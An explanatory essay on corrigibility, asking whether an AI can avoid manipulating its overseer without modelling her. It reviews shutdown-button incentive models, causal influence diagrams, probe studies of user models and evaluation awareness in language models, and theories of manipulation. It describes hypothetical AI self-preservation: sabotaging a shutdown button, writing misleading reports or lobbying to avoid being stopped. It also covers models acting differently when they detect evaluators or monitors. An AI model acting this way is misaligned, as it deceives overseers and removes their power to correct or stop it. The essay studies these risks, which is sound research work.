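# Whether an AI system can avoid manipulating its overseer without representing the overseer

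## The shutdown button and the person behind it

An AI system is corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown without resisting them or improperly influencing the people who give them. Its overseer is the person or group entitled to stop or correct it. AI safety researchers often study corrigibility through a toy problem, a system with a shutdown button, and some of their methods remove the system's reason to interfere with the button. These methods don't need a model of the person who presses it. It is a harder question whether a system can also avoid manipulating that person's judgement without any information about how people think.

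Suppose an assistant runs a software project and writes a weekly report on its own progress. The report is the overseer's only view of the project. She reads it on Friday and, if she thinks the work is going wrong, presses a button that stops the assistant. After a bad week, the assistant has two ways to keep running. It can disable the button, for example by altering the code that detects a press, or it can leave the button working and write a misleading report so that she doesn't want to press it. An engineer who inspected the shutdown mechanism would discover the sabotage, but would find nothing wrong if the assistant had only misled the overseer, because she could still stop it at any time.

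### Why a system may gain from not being stopped

An objective is the quantity that designers set a system to maximize. In the simplest designs, it is a sum of rewards, which are numbers that score outcomes, such as one point for every feature the assistant finishes. Many papers use "utility" for much the same thing. A policy is the rule the system uses to pick an action based on what it can observe. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected reward, which is the average reward over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

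An assistant that has been shut down can't finish any features, so policies under which it keeps running tend to score higher, even if it has no wish to survive. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, therefore list self-preservation as an instrumental goal, meaning one that is useful for achieving almost any other goal. They allow for exceptions, especially where other agents react to the system's goals.

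Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, the paper that introduced the notion, worked the point out in a model with three steps. The system acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the system acts once more. Suppose the system can pay a cost χ in ordinary work to raise the chance that the button stays unpressed. Write p for that chance if the system behaves normally, δ for the increase, v for the value of carrying on after the manipulation, and c for the payoff from shutting down as told. The manipulation pays whenever

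δ · (v − c) > p · χ.

The left side is the extra chance of carrying on, multiplied by how much better carrying on is than stopping. The right side is the lost work, counted only in the cases where nobody would have pressed the button. If c is low enough, the left side is larger. If the designers set c too high, the system gains by getting itself stopped, possibly by doing something alarming on purpose. (*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), which proposes building systems that aim at their own shutdown, argues that this last problem is not so serious.) An indifference method changes the objective so that the system gains nothing by causing or preventing the press.

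An agent can also gain by influencing the people who control the button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) simulates an agent that runs a car factory for 25 time steps. Each petrol car earns the agent 2 points before the public presses a "stop petrol car production" button and loses it 2 points afterwards, while an electric car always earns 1. Without lobbying, the public finishes deliberating and presses the button at the end of step six. In each step, the agent can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining capacity to lobby for a later press. A step of lobbying therefore loses the agent 2 points, but each extra step of petrol production earns it 20 points instead of the 10 it would earn from electric cars.

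With no lobbying power, the agent makes petrol cars for six steps and then switches. With any lobbying power, it lobbies for delay. In the runs where one act of lobbying postpones the button press by at least a step and a half, people never press the button. The agent still responds correctly whenever people do press it, so a test of the button alone would find no fault.

### How to read a causal influence diagram

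A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, outcomes and rewards whose arrows show what affects what. For the assistant, a small one looks like this:

report → overseer's belief → button → shutdown → reward

The report is a decision, which researchers usually draw as a square. The reward is drawn as a diamond or an octagon, and no arrows lead out of it. Everything between the two is an ordinary variable, drawn as a circle. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. An arrow into a decision instead marks something the system can observe when it decides. A fuller diagram of this case would have such an arrow, often dotted, from the true state of the project to the report.

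No arrow runs directly from the overseer's belief to the reward, so her belief affects the reward only through the button. Tampering would add an arrow directly from one of the assistant's decisions to shutdown, bypassing both her belief and the button.

Such a diagram shows which incentives a system could have. A system has an instrumental control incentive over a variable when it can gain reward by influencing that variable. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and colleagues proved that a diagram with a single decision permits such an incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to a reward. The chain does not guarantee the incentive, because the graph leaves out numerical values. If shutdown did not reduce the assistant's reward, the chain would remain without the incentive. In the diagram above, the overseer's belief meets the condition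 for a possible incentive, as does the button.

*Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) gives a general diagram for shutdown problems. It includes an early decision by the system, a request from the human, a later decision whether to obey, the shutdown itself, and the human's utility. The paper's example is a chatbot rewarded in training for the time a user spends talking to it. The chatbot might shape the conversation so that the user never asks to stop, or it might open a new chat window after the user has asked. The diagram separates the request from the shutdown because a request does not always lead to shutdown, for instance when the system has set up other programs that keep running.

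The variables in the analyst's diagram are parts of the world. "Overseer's belief" stands for something in the overseer's head, and its place in the graph does not imply that the assistant represents it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) describes incentive analysis as a way to predict behaviour, imperfectly, without knowing how the system works inside, on the assumption that the system is smart enough to do what helps it reach its goals. A diagram can therefore show that misleading the overseer would help the assistant reach its goals, but not whether the assistant is able to discover this.

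### The 2015 definition and its formal version

Soares, Fallenstein and their co-authors Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong call a system corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set at least four requirements:

1. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
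3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least tells the programmers about the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

The ban on manipulation concerns people, but the paper's mathematics mostly leaves them out. Soares and colleagues ask for a utility function (a formula that assigns a value to each course of events) that meets at least five conditions. It must give the system an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button, but no incentive to prevent or cause a press. It must give the system an incentive to build further agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands. Otherwise, it should lead the system to pursue its normal objective.

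None of these conditions mentions a programmer, and the model behind them barely represents one. For each first action the system could take, the model contains a probability that the button is then pressed, and that number covers whatever happens in the programmer's mind in between. The "manipulative actions" in the proofs are actions that score worse on the system's normal objective and change the probability of a press. The paper gives both deceiving the programmers and physically blocking them as examples. Holtman's model works the same way. It uses one function to describe how the world moves from each state to the next, including people, their emotions and institutions, falling apples and the weather.

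The formal version still covers some persuasion. If the assistant has an incentive to write a soothing report *in order to* avoid a button press, then it has an incentive to prevent a press, which the conditions rule out. Holtman treats the factory's lobbying as a breach of this same condition. But the conditions cover persuasion only through its effect on the button, which leaves two kinds of gap.

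Soares and colleagues say that their formula is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. The assistant might manipulate its overseer into giving it more computing power, or into a different idea of what the project is for, without changing the chance that she presses the shutdown button. An action can also change that chance without manipulating anyone. In an example they give, a system takes extra care to make a new subsystem corrigible, which helps convince the programmers that the system itself is corrigible.

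The paper also presents the button as a small model to start from, not the whole of corrigibility. It lists psychological manipulation among the things a capable system might try, and it acknowledges that what corrigible behaviour involves is not yet clear. The gap between button and person is therefore less an error in the paper than a part of the definition that has not yet been formalised.

### What the question contains

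The question of whether a system can avoid manipulating its overseer without representing her involves at least three issues, and an answer to one does not necessarily apply to the others.

Every useful report changes its reader's beliefs, so a ban on all influence would be a ban on reporting. A definition of non-manipulation therefore has to distinguish informing the overseer from manipulating her, and the candidate criteria (deception, pressure, bypassing her judgement) are mostly facts about her. The 2015 wording also forbids *attempts* to manipulate, which, as Carey and Everitt point out, makes corrigibility partly a matter of intention. Their own definition depends only on the system's behaviour and its consequences. They describe the relation between that definition and the ban on manipulation as the subtle part of the comparison.

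Another question is whether the objective has to mention the person. Soares and colleagues reject the obvious way to do so, which is to penalize the system for deceiving or manipulating her. They argue that a system that still gains from its programmers' false beliefs will search for odd ways to produce them that the penalty doesn't define as deception. Even if the designers expect the search to fail, they have built something that looks for ways to harm them. In the paper's comparison, nobody fixes a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

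Other approaches leave deception out of the objective. Everitt, Lea and Hutter describe methods that make a system indifferent to an event such as shutdown, and methods that make it act as if the event were certain not to happen. Both need a description of the event but not of the overseer. Everitt and his colleagues contrast these methods with designs in which the system is uncertain about its reward and learns about it from a human's behaviour. Such a system has to represent the human, because it treats the human's decision to switch it off as evidence that being off is better.

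The remaining question is whether the running system must model the person, regardless of what its objective refers to. A human model is any part of a system that carries information about how people think, judge or respond. Holtman's factory agent has an objective defined only in terms of cars and a button, but it predicts the effects of its lobbying by running a perfect copy of its toy universe, including the people in it. It therefore has a complete human model.

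Everitt and colleagues describe the reverse combination, a system that has a model of the person but no incentive to change her. They start with a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Because posts affect the user's opinions and her opinions affect what she clicks, the system can gain by changing her opinions. For example, it might show posts that stir strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's preferences, instead of her actual clicks. This builds a model of the user into the reward, but it removes the incentive to change her opinions, provided that the model accurately predicts what the original user would click.

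### Two opposed claims

On one view, a system without a human model cannot carry out targeted manipulation, meaning manipulation fitted to what is known about a particular person or kind of person, because fitting a message to someone requires information about what works on them. An assistant that has detailed information about code but none about readers cannot work out which sentence would calm its overseer, even if calming her would help it reach its goal. This view is part of a broader case for caution. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant observe that much safety research relies on systems that learn human values from what people say, do or approve of, and they give several reasons to be cautious about any design that uses human models.

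The opposing view is that such a system can still influence its overseer and cannot detect that it is doing so. A side effect is an influence that a system exerts but does not use as a means to its reward, and the incentive test is designed to exclude side effects. Everitt and colleagues note that every optimal policy may push some variable in a particular direction even though no chain of arrows leads from that variable to the reward. Suppose the assistant earns reward for short reports and loses nothing if it is stopped. Setbacks take longer to explain than successes, so it cuts them. Over a few months the overseer grows more confident in the project than she should be, although the assistant was not trying to affect her confidence. Without a human model, the assistant cannot predict that effect. People who hold this view would want it to have one, so that it could foresee how a report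 will affect its reader and write a different report.

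## What it means for a system to represent its overseer

Both claims depend on whether a system has a human model, which is seldom a yes-or-no matter. Systems can differ in where information about the overseer is stored and, independently, in how detailed it is. "The assistant represents its overseer" could mean that the assistant can predict when she will press the button, or only that its designers trained it on her ratings. The information could be only that a button exists, or it could include what worries her.

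### Where the information sits

The most obvious place for a representation of the overseer is the running system's world model, the part that predicts what will happen next. Holtman's factory agent has its human model there.

The objective can contain information about a person too, as in the recommender that Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding for predicted clicks. But an objective can also mention a person without containing any information about her. For example, "Maximize the overseer's rating" doesn't specify what the overseer rates highly.

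Information about the overseer can also be in the training signal. Developers train many systems by scoring their outputs and adjusting their internal numbers so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. If the overseer gives the scores and tends to prefer cheerful reports, the assistant ends up writing cheerful reports. Her ratings contained the information that cheerfulness pleases her, but the trained assistant need not contain it in any form that would let it predict her reaction to a new kind of report.

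Finally, the information may exist only in the designers' analysis, for example as the circle for the overseer's belief in a causal influence diagram.

A system can have information about people in several of these places at once, and removing it from one doesn't change the others. If the designers delete the assistant's explicit model of its reader, the assistant still has its habit of writing cheerfully.

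### How rich it is

For the assistant that writes weekly reports, four levels are worth telling apart:

1. **The button as a physical event.** A signal on a certain line ends the assistant's process. The person who sends the signal does not figure in the model.
2. **A regularity from message to response.** Reports that contain the word "delay" precede a button press more often than reports that don't.
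3. **A model of beliefs and goals.** The overseer wants the project finished by June, and she presses the button if she thinks it will miss that date.
4. **A model of what the overseer believes about the system.** She suspects that the assistant plays down setbacks, so she discounts its good news.

Systems at the second and third levels make different predictions when the overseer learns something from another source. Suppose a client phones and tells her that the deadline has moved to September. If the assistant has a model of her beliefs and goals, and learns of the call, it can predict that "delay" will no longer alarm her. If it has only the regularity, it will keep predicting button presses until enough new reports have corrected the count. Psychologists use false-belief stories to test for the same ability in people. A character puts something in a drawer, someone else moves it while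 she is out, and the listener has to predict where she will look. To answer correctly, the listener must distinguish the character's belief from the facts.

The levels measure how much information a system has, not who that information is about. A system can have a detailed model of people in general and no information about its own overseer.

### Five cases

| System | Where information about people sits | How rich it is |
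|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Designers' analysis, and one number in the objective | Below the first level |
| Program that tests two headlines | World model and objective | Message to response, for readers as a group |
| Recommender with user vectors | World model, objective and training signal | Message to response, person by person |
| Theorem prover | Designers' analysis, and the choice of theorems | Below the first level |
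| Chatbot trained on human text | World model and training signal | Beliefs and goals, with some signs of the fourth level |

A thermostat compares the room's temperature with a set point and switches the heating on or off. The set point contains a little information about what the person who chose it finds comfortable, so on a broad definition it is a human model. But nothing in the device predicts what she will do. The thermostat falls below the first level because it doesn't even represent that she could cut the power.

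The headline program shows each of two headlines to a random half of a news site's visitors, counts the clicks, and keeps the winner. Its two click rates predict how readers respond to a message but don't explain why. The overseer, however, is the editor who can switch the program off, and the program has no information about her. If someone used it to compare two versions of the weekly report and had it count button presses instead of clicks, it would have a second-level model of the overseer.

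A simple recommender stores a list of numbers (a vector) for each user and each item, and predicts a click from how well the two vectors match. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit past clicks. This is richer than two click rates because the system can predict a user's response to an item she has never seen. Her vector may well correlate with her politics. The system still belongs at the second level, because nothing in it separates what she believes from what is true or from what she wants. If she learned that a story she was following was a hoax, the system's predictions would change only after her clicks did.

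A theorem prover applies rules of logic to strings of symbols until a checker accepts the result. Kumar and Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* lists theorem proving as a task that is independent of humans, but adds that even abstract puzzles contain information about the people who designed them. The choice of theorems reveals a little about what mathematicians care about. That information doesn't help the prover, because the checker's verdict doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. This is true only of a prover that searches by formal rules. A prover built on a language model that learned from human writing belongs in the same category as the chatbot.

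A chatbot starts as a language model that learns to predict text people wrote. Information about what a writer believes and wants helps predict how a letter of complaint continues, so training favours models that encode it. Developers then usually train the model further on people's ratings of its answers. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle, 2026) proposes testing for the second level by having the model write the user's next message, to see whether it encodes anything about what follows its own reply. To test whether a chatbot belongs higher on the scale, researchers have mostly studied its internal workings.

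### How to look for a representation inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers computes thousands of numbers, called activations. To find out whether these unlabeled numbers carry information about the user's age, a researcher runs the model on conversations with users of known age and records the activations at one layer. The researcher then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict age from the activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, and its weights define a direction in the space of possible activations. Finally, the researcher scores the probe on conversations it wasn't trained on.

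A high score shows that the probe can read the information from the model's activations, but the model might never use it. Researchers therefore intervene, usually by steering. They add the probe's direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes.

Both steps need controls. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained 480 probes, one for each of 80 layers on each of six datasets, and compared them with random directions and with classifiers that used only the prompt's length or its special tokens.

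Probing and steering can also give conflicting results. A common score for probes is the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a direction for truthfulness in the language model Gemma that had an AUROC of only 0.596, yet steering along it still changed the model's behaviour. A poor probe score is therefore weak evidence that a direction has no effect on behaviour.

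### Evidence for user models in language models

In an early and influential study, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues looked for four user attributes (age, gender, education and socioeconomic status) in LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chat model whose internals can be inspected. They found no suitable set of real conversations with labelled users, so they collected 13,900 conversations in which language models played users with a given attribute. They added an unfinished sentence, such as "I think the age of this user is", to each conversation and trained linear probes on the activations at the end of that sentence. On conversations not used in training, the best probes predicted the right category 94 to 98% of the time.

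For the interventions, Chen and colleagues trained a second set of probes at the end of the user's last message, without the added sentence. These probes were slightly less accurate at reading the attributes but better at steering the model. The researchers asked the model 30 questions for each attribute while pushing its activations towards opposite settings, such as high and low status. GPT-4, acting as judge, matched the answers to the right settings in 93 to 100% of cases. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights before the intervention. With the user set to low socioeconomic status, it claimed that no direct flights were available.

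The reading accuracies are much weaker evidence than they look. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the same conversations without a language model, using only which words and short letter sequences occurred in them. It scored 92 to 98%, and every reading probe's accuracy fell within the classifier's margin of error. The role-players had written the attribute into their lines, so almost anything that preserves the wording would pass the test.

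Garg proposes measuring a probe by how much of the available room it fills:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is how well simple features of the input predict the property being probed, and the ceiling is how well the whole input could predict it. For the user attributes, the floor is so close to 1 that a probe can barely exceed it. Other probes do well on this measure. One, which other researchers trained to detect whether statements comparing numbers are true, scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier based on wording scored 0.49, which is chance. Garg concludes that the user-attribute accuracies neither establish nor rule out a user model.

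This objection does not apply to the interventions, which are the better evidence in the dashboard study. They show that the model's answers depend on something that corresponds to the user's status. It is less certain whether the model works out a user's status in an ordinary conversation, where nobody has written it in.

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied models in conditions closer to ordinary use. They used about 27,000 real conversations, about 31,000 adversarial prompts, and three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). For each conversation, they asked the model multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including income, emotional state and intent. They used its answers as the labels, whether or not they were correct, because they wanted to capture the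 model's own picture of the user.

They then passed that picture through a bottleneck of 128 numbers. One copy of the model reads the conversation, and a learned map compresses its activations into those numbers. A second copy receives only a question about the user, and another learned map writes the numbers into its activations. Training changes only the two maps and continues until the second copy answers as the model does when it has the whole conversation. Any information the second copy has about this particular user must have come through the 128 numbers.

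Holmov and colleagues could change the answers by editing these numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B, they shifted the numbers from the average for one value of an attribute towards the average for another, for example from "male" to "female". This flipped 78% of the answers about that attribute, while an equally large shift computed from the raw activations flipped 21% and a random shift flipped 13%. The advantage over these other shifts was smaller in the other two models. The edits also changed answers about the other attributes 37% of the time. Editing the user's apparent intent changed how often Llama refused harmful requests, so the user model affects more than answers to questions about the user.

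Holmov and colleagues also trained probes with an older method, using prompts that open with an explicit cue about who the user is. On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.99 on similar prompts and 0.43 on natural conversations with Llama. A model's activations when the user's identity is stated are evidently a poor guide to its activations when it infers that identity.

### Beliefs, and beliefs about the system

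Age and income are facts about a person, and a system could track them without a model of her beliefs. The evidence for the third level comes from false-belief stories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 experiment with probes on two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. Both seemed to represent what a character believes separately from what the reader knows, but the representation of the character's belief shifted with changes in wording that should have made no difference. According to the survey, models that can state another person's belief also don't always act in line with it. On this evidence from small models, chatbots reach the third level, but unreliably.

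(The word "belief" needs care when it refers to the model, too. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden quantity inferred from a model's outputs, and test how well it predicts them. They find that the notion is useful for highly capable models. A user model in this sense needs no inner experience.)

The fourth level, what the overseer believes about the system, is harder to establish. One of the 13 attributes in the study by Holmov and colleagues is whether the user trusts AI or is sceptical of it. But the direction from sceptical to trusting almost coincided with the directions from hostile to conversational and from adversarial to benign, so the models may have represented little more than the user's general friendliness.

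The overseer of a public chatbot is rarely the user and is more likely someone who tests or monitors the model for the developer. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for a distinction between evaluators and ordinary users in six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They built a direction in each model's activations from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair tells the model it is talking to a real user, and the other tells it that it is talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer of each model, the direction separated real users' prompts from those of an honesty benchmark with an AUROC above 0.7. Steering along it made the models they tried it on more likely to mention being tested. However, an AUROC of 0.7 is modest, and part of the signal may reflect style, because benchmark prompts differ from real ones in style as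 well as in who sends them.

In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues compared how Anthropic's model Claude behaved when given the names and email addresses of 280 different users. The group included 23 well-known AI safety researchers, who are about as close to real overseers as named users get. Eight of the ten users who produced the largest shifts in behaviour were from this group. When the user was identified as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's stated confidence that it would act as it had just said fell by 5 percentage points. In the same comparison, confidence fell in 22 of 24 models from several companies, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. Average shifts for famous AI researchers were small, around 1.4 points on this measure, and Claude's reasoning mentioned who the user was in fewer than 1% of trials.

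These results show that models respond differently to particular people who might oversee them, but a learned association with a name would be enough to produce those responses. The clearest signs of the fourth level are in the reasoning that models write before they answer. Researchers at OpenAI found in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that some models reason about what a monitor can see and what a hidden grader will reward.

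### What would count as having no model of the overseer

A system does not represent its overseer if nothing in the running system or its objective would help it predict how the overseer responds to what it does. This standard is more useful than requiring that no part of the system carry any information about people, which even the thermostat would fail. The thermostat and the rule-based prover meet the more useful standard. The headline program also meets it with respect to its editor, until someone gives it her reactions to count. To keep meeting the standard, a system must therefore continue to lack such information while it runs. An assistant that logs its reports and the button presses that followed has the material for a second-level model, even if it started with no information about its overseer.

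It is hard to confirm by inspection that a finished system doesn't represent its overseer. The method of Holmov and colleagues finds only the attributes that researchers list, and the Gemma result shows that a probe can miss a direction that affects behaviour. According to Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, a proposal to restrict an AI to approved models of minds would probably require, among other things, a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human.

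A record of what went into the system is better evidence. Garg cites a result from information theory that no representation carries more information about a target than its input does. If nothing about the overseer, or about people like her, reached the system through its design, data or operation, it has nothing to build a model of her from. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore expect an AI trained in an algorithmically generated virtual world to be much less likely to model humans than one trained on human text and video.

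A model trained on human text fails this test from the start. People wrote that text mostly for other people, and much of it records how readers reacted, as in negotiations, replies to complaints, and managers' answers to progress reports. Restricting the training data to computer code would reduce the problem without removing it, because programmers also write comments and explanations to persuade their reviewers. Some of this information is present before developers turn a language model into a chatbot. In the Olmo models, whose developers published versions from several stages of training, Heidari and colleagues could already separate evaluation prompts from ordinary ones in the base version, before any training as an assistant. Later training made the separation sharper.

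Manipulation can target a kind of person as well as an individual. A chatbot's training data may never mention its overseer, but it contains information about managers who read weekly reports, because they are common. So if the chatbot never manipulates its overseer, the reason can't be that it had no information about people like her.

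## What it means to manipulate someone

An assistant may write its overseer honest reports or misleading ones, whether or not it has information about people like her. Whether it manipulates her depends on the definition of manipulation, and philosophers haven't agreed on one. Most place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons she can weigh, and coercion, which leaves her no acceptable alternative.

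The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) starts from ten tactics that Irving might use to change Tonya's plans. They include charming her, exaggerating the advantages of what he wants, making her feel guilty, nagging her, threatening to sulk, and making her doubt her own judgement. An assistant could use several of these in its weekly reports, for example by exaggerating its progress, asking every Friday for one more month, or remarking that stopping now would waste a year of the team's work. It is hard to cover all ten tactics with a single definition, because some mislead the target and others put pressure on her while she knows what is going on.

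The definitions also differ on whether the manipulator must represent the target's mind or only the person judging the case must do so.

### Hidden influence

One influential view is that manipulation is hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) illustrate this in *Online Manipulation* with a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she offers overtime pay, or if she points out that they would earn more commission because summer shoppers stay out later. She coerces them if she threatens to fire anyone who refuses. In these cases they understand why they are staying late. If she makes the threat without the authority to carry it out, she manipulates them, because they can see that she is influencing them but not how.

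Manipulation can lead to a good outcome. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis but agrees that he shouldn't drink. If his friends offer him fine martinis, they tempt him openly and he makes his own choice. Other friends might know that he worries about his weight and quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them. These friends manipulate him, even though he ends up doing what he thinks he should.

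On this account, the manipulator must intend its influence to stay hidden, so it needs some idea of what the target will notice. That is information about her mind, not only her behaviour. Susser and colleagues add that exploiting a person's vulnerabilities requires knowing what they are and how to use them. This knowledge can be general. For example, patients seem more likely to choose an operation if told that 90% survive it than if told that 10% die, and an assistant could exploit the same tendency in an overseer it knows nothing else about. A companion article, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), includes targeting vulnerabilities in its definition of online manipulation, whereas *Online Manipulation* treats such targeting only as something that makes manipulation worse.

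The judge needs even more information on Susser and colleagues' account, because they hold that manipulation has happened only if it worked. The judge has to find out what the suspect intended, what the target was aware of, and whether the influence affected her decision. That evidence is often unavailable, so they turn to "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. To identify such a practice, the judge needs to understand how people in general respond, but not how this particular target does.

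The main objection is that some manipulation is open. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people commonly call nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips manipulative. A teenager who nags for a new phone doesn't even hide the intention, which is all that some philosophers require to be hidden. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows the case of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes to New York, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. Susser and colleagues deny that open guilt trips are manipulation. On their view, the father coerced his daughter if she couldn't resist, and if she could, she acted for a bad reason.

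Klenk also has an argument against requiring manipulation to be hidden, one that doesn't depend on intuitions about cases. Under that requirement, an act stops being manipulation as soon as the target notices it, even by luck. If an assistant gave two overseers the same misleading report, it would have manipulated only the one who failed to see through it. Policymakers might also conclude that they should teach people to spot tricks and do nothing about those who use them. This is a good objection to a definition that requires success, but it has less force against the notion of a manipulative practice, which depends on what one should expect of a strategy and not on how one reader reacts.

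### Faulty beliefs, desires and emotions

In a 1996 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, the philosopher Robert Noggle argued that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and that to manipulate someone is to try to make hers fall short of them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and a pattern of attention if it dwells on what matters less for the choice at hand. The assistant could try to give its overseer a false belief by claiming that all tests pass when some fail, or an unsuitable emotion by raising needless alarm about the consequences of stopping. It could distort her attention by putting eight paragraphs about a new feature ahead of one line about a security hole.

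Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant effort to clarify the concept. Noggle judges whether influence leads someone astray by the manipulator's own standards, so an assistant manipulates its overseer only if it has a view of what she ought to believe and tries to move her away from it. If it sincerely overestimates its progress and reports that estimate to her, it doesn't manipulate her. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which the assistant's opinion doesn't matter and whoever judges the case has to decide what the overseer ought to have believed.

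Susser and colleagues intended the martini cases as counterexamples to Noggle. The open tempters give their friend a desire for something he has good reason to avoid, and the covert posters improve his decision. Open pressure is also a problem for Noggle's account, since nagging and emotional blackmail don't obviously give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover such tactics. He argued that pressure works when the target gives in against her own better judgement, and that giving in is a mistake just as a false belief is. In his encyclopedia entry, Noggle leaves open whether this will prove convincing.

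### Careless influence

Klenk's own account concerns how the manipulator chooses its means. Someone acts manipulatively if two conditions hold:

1. They aim to get the target to do, think or feel something by some method.
2. They disregard whether the method reveals to the target any reasons she may have for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Manipulation can lead someone to do what they have good reason to do. A parent who tricks a child into going to bed may be entirely right about bedtime, but still manipulates the child if the parent chose the trick only because it works. Klenk suspects that such manipulation is often permissible, and uses the word "manipulation" without moral judgement.

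The father's guilt trip counts as manipulation on this account, and so do advertisements whose target sees through them. In another of Klenk's examples, an expert in online marketing sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her 30th birthday approaches. She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt whether she should stay childless. The account also helps with a case that is difficult for anyone who equates manipulation with non-rational influence. Graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking don't seem manipulative, even if they tell the viewer nothing new. For Klenk, whether they are manipulative depends on whether the health authority would have used them even if they had not helped viewers appreciate any reason to quit.

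An assistant could meet these conditions with very little information about people. Suppose it aims to keep the button unpressed and has only a tally of which words preceded a press. It leaves out "delay" because presses have often followed that word, whether or not the remaining words help the overseer see a reason to let it continue. Whether this is manipulation depends on what "disregard" means. If only something that can consider reasons can disregard them, the assistant doesn't manipulate her. But Klenk writes that the manipulator's attitude need not be conscious, and describes it as a readiness to use the same method even if that method revealed no reasons. This supports the reading on which the assistant does manipulate her.

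The judge would need more than the tally. The judge has to know which reports would have shown the overseer the reasons, and then ask whether the assistant's choice depended on that.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition will cover every case. In a 2025 book discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features that come in degrees, including "getting into the target's head", exploiting her vulnerabilities, and lacking transparency. On this view, influence is more clearly manipulation when the influencer has a model of the target, but it can be manipulation without one.

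### Four axes for AI systems

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) looked for notions of manipulation that fit systems whose designers didn't intend it. They describe four axes (incentives, intent, covertness and harm) but don't combine them into one definition.

A causal influence diagram can help show whether a system has an incentive to change a person. Such an incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because the system may never learn to act on it. It isn't necessary either, because a system with random initial settings has a tiny chance of behaving as manipulatively as any other.

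Intent separates a systematic pattern from an accident, such as a misleading report produced while a system tries out actions at random. Carroll and colleagues ascribe intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They cite Hal Ashton, whose test requires that the system has alternatives, can observe when the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. They also cite Zachary Kenton and colleagues, who define an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. If percentages soothed the old overseer but alarm a new one, and retraining on the new overseer's reactions would make the assistant drop them, the assistant arguably meets Kenton and colleagues' definition without having to foresee how she will react.

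Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Researchers can't measure it just by asking her whether she is aware, because the question may prompt her to say yes, and she may be wrong about how the system works.

Measuring harm requires comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The person's original opinions are a poor baseline because people change their minds anyway and often benefit from it, as when a news service keeps them informed. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that a tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

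An AI system may divide up the world differently from people, with no boundary between a person's beliefs and her preferences. Its planning might then not look like planning to influence a mind, even if it has that result. A researcher could search such a system for a model of the overseer's beliefs, find none, and wrongly conclude that the system can't manipulate the overseer.

### A formal definition of deception

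Carroll and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Researchers broadly agree, they report, that a deceiver intends to cause someone to have a belief that the deceiver takes to be false. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), turned this idea into a definition for formal models of interacting agents. In outline, a sender S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

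1. S intentionally causes T to believe φ,
2. φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

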